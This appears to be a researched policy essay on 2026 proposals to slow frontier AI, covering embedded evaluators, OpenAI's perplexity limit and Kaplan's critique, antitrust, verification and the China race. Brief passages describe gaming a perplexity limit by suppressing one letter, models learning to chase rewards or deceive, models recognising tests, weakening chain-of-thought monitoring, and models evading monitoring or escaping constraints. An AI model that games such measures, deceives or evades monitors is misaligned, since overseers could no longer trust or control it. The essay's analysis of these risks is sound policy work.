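| July 28 | "Pacing the Frontier" statement | Nothing; their staff ask the US government for help | Nobody | There is nothing to breach |
| September 12 | Amodei's call for pacing | Anthropic and OpenAI will let outside evaluators work inside the company | The evaluators | The evaluators can report it |
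| September 29 | White House Accord | Six companies will form safety teams and hire auditors by December 31 | The auditors | No legal penalty, because the commitments are voluntary |
| November 30 | Altman and Brockman's proposal | Nothing yet; they want common limits on capability | They name nobody | They name no penalty |
| December 4 | Kaplan's reply | Anthropic offers to work on shared measures | Auditors inside each company, if others accept the idea | None, because it is only an offer |

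### A petition, an essay and an accord

"Pacing the Frontier", published by AI company employees, says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to create them. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on the first day. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Those who gave their names included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

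Most of the signatories didn't want a pause in July. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's help. The signatures show that people at rival companies share the worry, but their employers didn't have to give anything up. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and wording that several competitors could accept was unlikely to include a limit.

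On September 4, the politicians who sponsored three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Eight days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he proposes three steps that companies and governments needn't take in strict order. First, each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked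 progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers couldn't have studied deception or autonomous action in models that were barely capable of either. Today's models are capable of both. He believes that if slowing down gained another year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, alignment researchers could greatly reduce the danger.

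Altman agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

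Musk's version of pacing is much weaker than Amodei's, because it wouldn't slow the research that worries Amodei most. Support for pacing is therefore narrower than it looks.

Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". But on September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI.) Amodei says that in the Accord, the White House advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, and Altman says the companies agreed to develop safety standards and best practices.

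The White House added deadlines on December 3, Reuters reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The auditors may start a month before they have common standards to audit against. These measures concern how carefully a company works but don't limit its speed. In Gan's model, audits without a speed limit remove only part of the danger.

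### A speed limit measured in perplexity

OpenAI's leaders proposed an actual limit. On November 22, Pachocki suggested how to measure it, and on November 30, Altman and Brockman set out the principles.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To find out how well it predicts, a developer runs it on text that it hasn't seen in training and notes p, the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Then:

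loss = the average of −ln p

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The values of −ln p are 0.69 and 2.08, so the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

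In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives the losses of several OpenAI models on the company's own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

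He prefers this measure partly because it has outlasted the usual tests, which models eventually master. It also works no matter who does the research. Pachocki thinks AI could make a rapid series of discoveries about pretraining as early as 2027, as it recently did in mathematics, and that work on alignment probably wouldn't keep up. Such discoveries would let a developer get a better model from the same chips, so a limit on computing power wouldn't prevent those improvements. Such a limit would already miss a lot, since most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, an account of Kaplan's reply.

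Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which he thinks is becoming less reliable.

Amodei wants to slow down until safety catches up. Altman and Brockman go further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would limit how far even a perfectly aligned AI could exceed human intelligence, because people might be unable to control something they can't understand. This limit could remain after safety catches up, and would rise only as people became more confident in the safeguards and more capable themselves. In the meantime, companies would have to give up products that might be perfectly safe.

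OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki set neither a number nor a date. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he didn't say who would verify the milestone. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot. Because the plan has no number, OpenAI has not yet given up anything under it, although it did reveal figures that help competitors judge its progress.

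### Why Kaplan thinks the limit would fail

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He thanks Pachocki for the data, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and says he is eager to work on shared measures. But he thinks loss alone would make a poor limit.

His main reason is that developers can make a model much more capable after pretraining, through reinforcement learning, without changing its loss. He compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests:

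| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a much more capable model. Similarly, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), by Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, gives an example of how a developer could cheat. They note that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign almost no probability to the tokens in ordinary text that contain a Z. If one token in 200 contained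 a Z, and the model gave each of those a probability of two in a billion, its average loss would rise by about 0.1. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then appear to have a loss of 0.80, but it would be just as useful for nearly everything.

A developer could also respond to a limit without cheating. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights Kaplan's warnings that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning and could use the waiting time to find better training methods. More reinforcement learning might make models less safe, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase its score or to deceive. The better training methods would be ready to use when the limit rose.

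Kaplan offers some evidence that larger pretrained models behave better. Anthropic's automated misalignment score, where lower is better, was 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest of the three. He admits that models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, so part of the apparent improvement may not be real.

The two scientists disagree less than the headlines suggested. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses the gains from reasoning, and he wants to use other measurements alongside it. He also acknowledged that no model can reach a loss of 0, because text is partly unpredictable, and that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. If the lowest possible loss were 0.6, a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable error, while a fall from 1.0 to 0.9 would remove only a quarter. Small improvements in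 loss could therefore correspond to larger and larger jumps in ability.

How much a perplexity limit would slow AI companies depends on how much of their progress comes from pretraining. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit would have done very little in those years. OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, and a limit adopted now would constrain the company much more. Larsen and colleagues also think that a simple ban on lower-perplexity models for the next few months would help, though less than other ways of slowing down.

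Kaplan would rather combine several checks. He wants to test finished models, including their ability to evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up research. He would also put auditors inside the companies and make each company wait before it uses a new model to develop the next one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that on November 30 Amodei had proposed making such a wait law, at 60 to 90 days, along with the government power to block unsafe models, which he already supported. Amodei's is the only proposal from an executive that would give somebody outside the companies the power to stop them, but Congress would have to pass it first.

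### Could a slowdown be an illegal cartel?

American competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and an agreement to delay better models could look like a violation. A safety motive may not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members, though the society argued that the ban protected public safety.

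On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders, by publicly supporting a slowdown, made an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Customers could lose from a slowdown, since they would pay the same subscription for a model that improved less. But the subscribers will need to show that the companies made an agreement, because rivals that each decide independently to slow down don't break the law against such agreements, even if they do it at the same time and praise one another for it.

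Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. In his essay he called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. Both are partly right. A company can publish its loss curve, give evaluators access or warn others about a dangerous training method without promising to hold anything back. An agreed limit on capability is harder to defend legally, because its purpose is to keep better products off the market for a while.

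In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could help companies know which conversations are legally safe. An exemption would protect companies better, but it might also protect deals about prices or customers that have nothing to do with safety.

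The companies may be able to avoid the problem by acting separately. Kaplan says labs could "individually" adopt the limits Pachocki suggested. That is probably legally safer than a signed agreement, and Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that rivals can sometimes sustain a slower pace without one. The legal risk grows if each company makes its promise conditional on the others', which a company afraid of falling behind would want to do. A limit imposed by Congress would avoid this risk, and competition law doesn't stop rivals from asking for one together.

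### What can one company see of another's training?

Rivals can see one another's releases, prices and public test scores, read investor documents, and watch data centres go up. But they can't see when a competitor starts training a model, how low the model's loss has fallen, or what the competitor's staff do with it before release. From outside, a data centre training a model looks much the same as one serving customers.

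Anthropic's delay in starting its next pretraining run shows how hard it is to verify a slowdown. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic told investors on October 26 that it had recently decided to delay the run by more than a month. The blogger accepts that the delay is probably real, because a false statement in a share prospectus can bring legal penalties. The risk of penalties gives rivals some reason to believe Anthropic, but it doesn't help them know when the delay will end.

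Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to develop stronger ones is even harder to check, because the company may use the model for safety and security work during those 14 days. Much research contributes to both safety and stronger models. For example, a better way to find a model's mistakes can make it safer and also produce a better successor. Anthropic decides which projects count as safety or security work.

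OpenAI has the same complaint about its competitors. Altman and Brockman write that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and that its September pause hurt its competitive position.

Embedded evaluators are the best answer so far. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some. A truce would need them at every leading company, and they would have to be able to stay even if the company disliked their findings. A company can end a voluntary arrangement, and Axios reported that New York legislator Alex Bores has accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states.

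Evaluators would also need a common measure. The published loss curves don't provide one, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Kaplan says outsiders can compare only the curves' shapes (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). This is partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a page into 1,000 tokens and has an average loss of 0.80 per token, while another splits the same page into 800 tokens and has an average loss of 0.95. The second appears worse, but its total loss for the page is 760, compared with 800 for the first, so it predicts the page better.

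An evaluator could solve that part by running every company's model on the same secret text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters. The result would still favour a company whose training data happened to resemble the test. Pachocki thinks researchers can find fair ways to compare models if the companies are willing to be open.

### "The Chinese won't pause"

The Trump administration's main objection is that American restraint would give China the lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter.

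Amodei accepts part of this. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian states. He therefore wants better protection against theft and copying, in addition to the chip export controls he already supported.

How much room this leaves for slowing down depends on why Chinese developers are so close behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six or seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American models. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers seem to close about half of that gap through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. They also benefit from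 published ideas and from buying training material months later at a much lower price.

If so, a slower leader would also slow its followers. Suppose American companies are seven months ahead and cut their speed by half. If Chinese companies continued at full speed, they would catch up in 14 months. If half of their progress came from following American models, their speed would fall by a quarter, and catching up would take 28 months. These proportions are invented, and the evidence on distillation is thin. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or research methods would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. Longer delays before release would probably preserve the lead, though they wouldn't slow research inside the companies.

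One of Amodei's measures, preventing distillation, complicates this argument. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the data lost to distillation by 90 to 99 percent. If the defences keep working, the American lead should grow, leaving more time for pacing. But Chinese developers would also learn to depend less on American models, so a later American slowdown would do less to slow them.

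Qian doubts that any lead would be large enough for the United States to slow down. When she asked people in Washington how large it would have to be, nobody had a clear answer. Officials who fear an undiscovered Chinese advantage can always ask for a larger lead, and the usual way to get one is to go faster. If she is right, better estimates of the lead won't settle whether to slow down, although a government could commit in advance to slowing down once its lead reached a certain size.

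In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether racing serves a country's interests. They argue that a race raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear conflict, and leaves too little time for safety research. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, which would make the prize smaller than supporters of racing assume. They think cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, would bring most of the benefits at much less risk. Bessent's argument holds only if the prize is large enough to decide everything and the winner can control what it has built. Amodei and Pachocki now doubt that companies could stay in control of AI while developing it at full speed.

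Most of the safety rules under discussion are also much milder than a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that they would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, and notes that most people who want to stop AI development want the US and China to stop together.

Chinese officials and state media have sent mixed signals. The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", Alberto reports. In November the country's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering an AI system's whole life. The same month *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion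 could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said the essay contained the strongest language on that danger in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

This gives some reason to doubt Bessent's certainty that China would never slow down, though none of it is an offer to do so. According to Amodei, the White House has also taken a small practical step by moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Export controls are a harder problem. The ones Amodei wants may make American companies more willing to accept a limit but China less willing, since they are the kind of barrier that the *Global Times* complains about.

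### Would an agreement protect the leaders?

Some critics think the leading companies would gain too much from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure produces a race to the bottom. But he objects that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and he doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece about Amodei's earlier proposals, compares him to a maker of patented drugs who designs the approval rules for generics.

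Whether an agreement would entrench the leading companies depends on its terms. A limit on capability would bind the most advanced company first and let the others catch up, so it would disadvantage Anthropic and OpenAI more than Mistral. Requiring audits, evaluators and proof that a model can be monitored would favor the leaders, because start-ups are less able to afford them. Evaluations would be a particular problem for developers that publish open weights, because they can't withdraw a model if an evaluator later finds it dangerous.

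An agreement could reduce this bias by applying the expensive duties only to companies near the ceiling, and by letting someone other than the leading companies decide where the ceiling is. Altman and Brockman say they want many companies to succeed and want standards to suit different technical approaches. But the few companies with the data to write those standards will probably write the first draft. For example, the measure OpenAI suggests is currently a test of how well a model predicts OpenAI's code.

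### The demand for a ban

Other critics think that pacing concedes too much. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, as well as strong public support. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the letter by the time the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote on the evening that Amodei published his outline for a law.

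Amodei opposes a halt, but he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Supporters of a ban can answer that a company earning billions from AI is badly placed to reach that conclusion.

A ban would remove two of the obstacles to a voluntary slowdown. Companies wouldn't need to agree with one another, so competition law wouldn't get in the way, and a careful American company wouldn't lose customers to a careless domestic rival. The government would still have to deal with China and find out what was happening inside data centres. It would also need a test of which AI is "too powerful", and whoever wrote the test would face the same dispute over measurement that Pachocki and Kaplan are having now.
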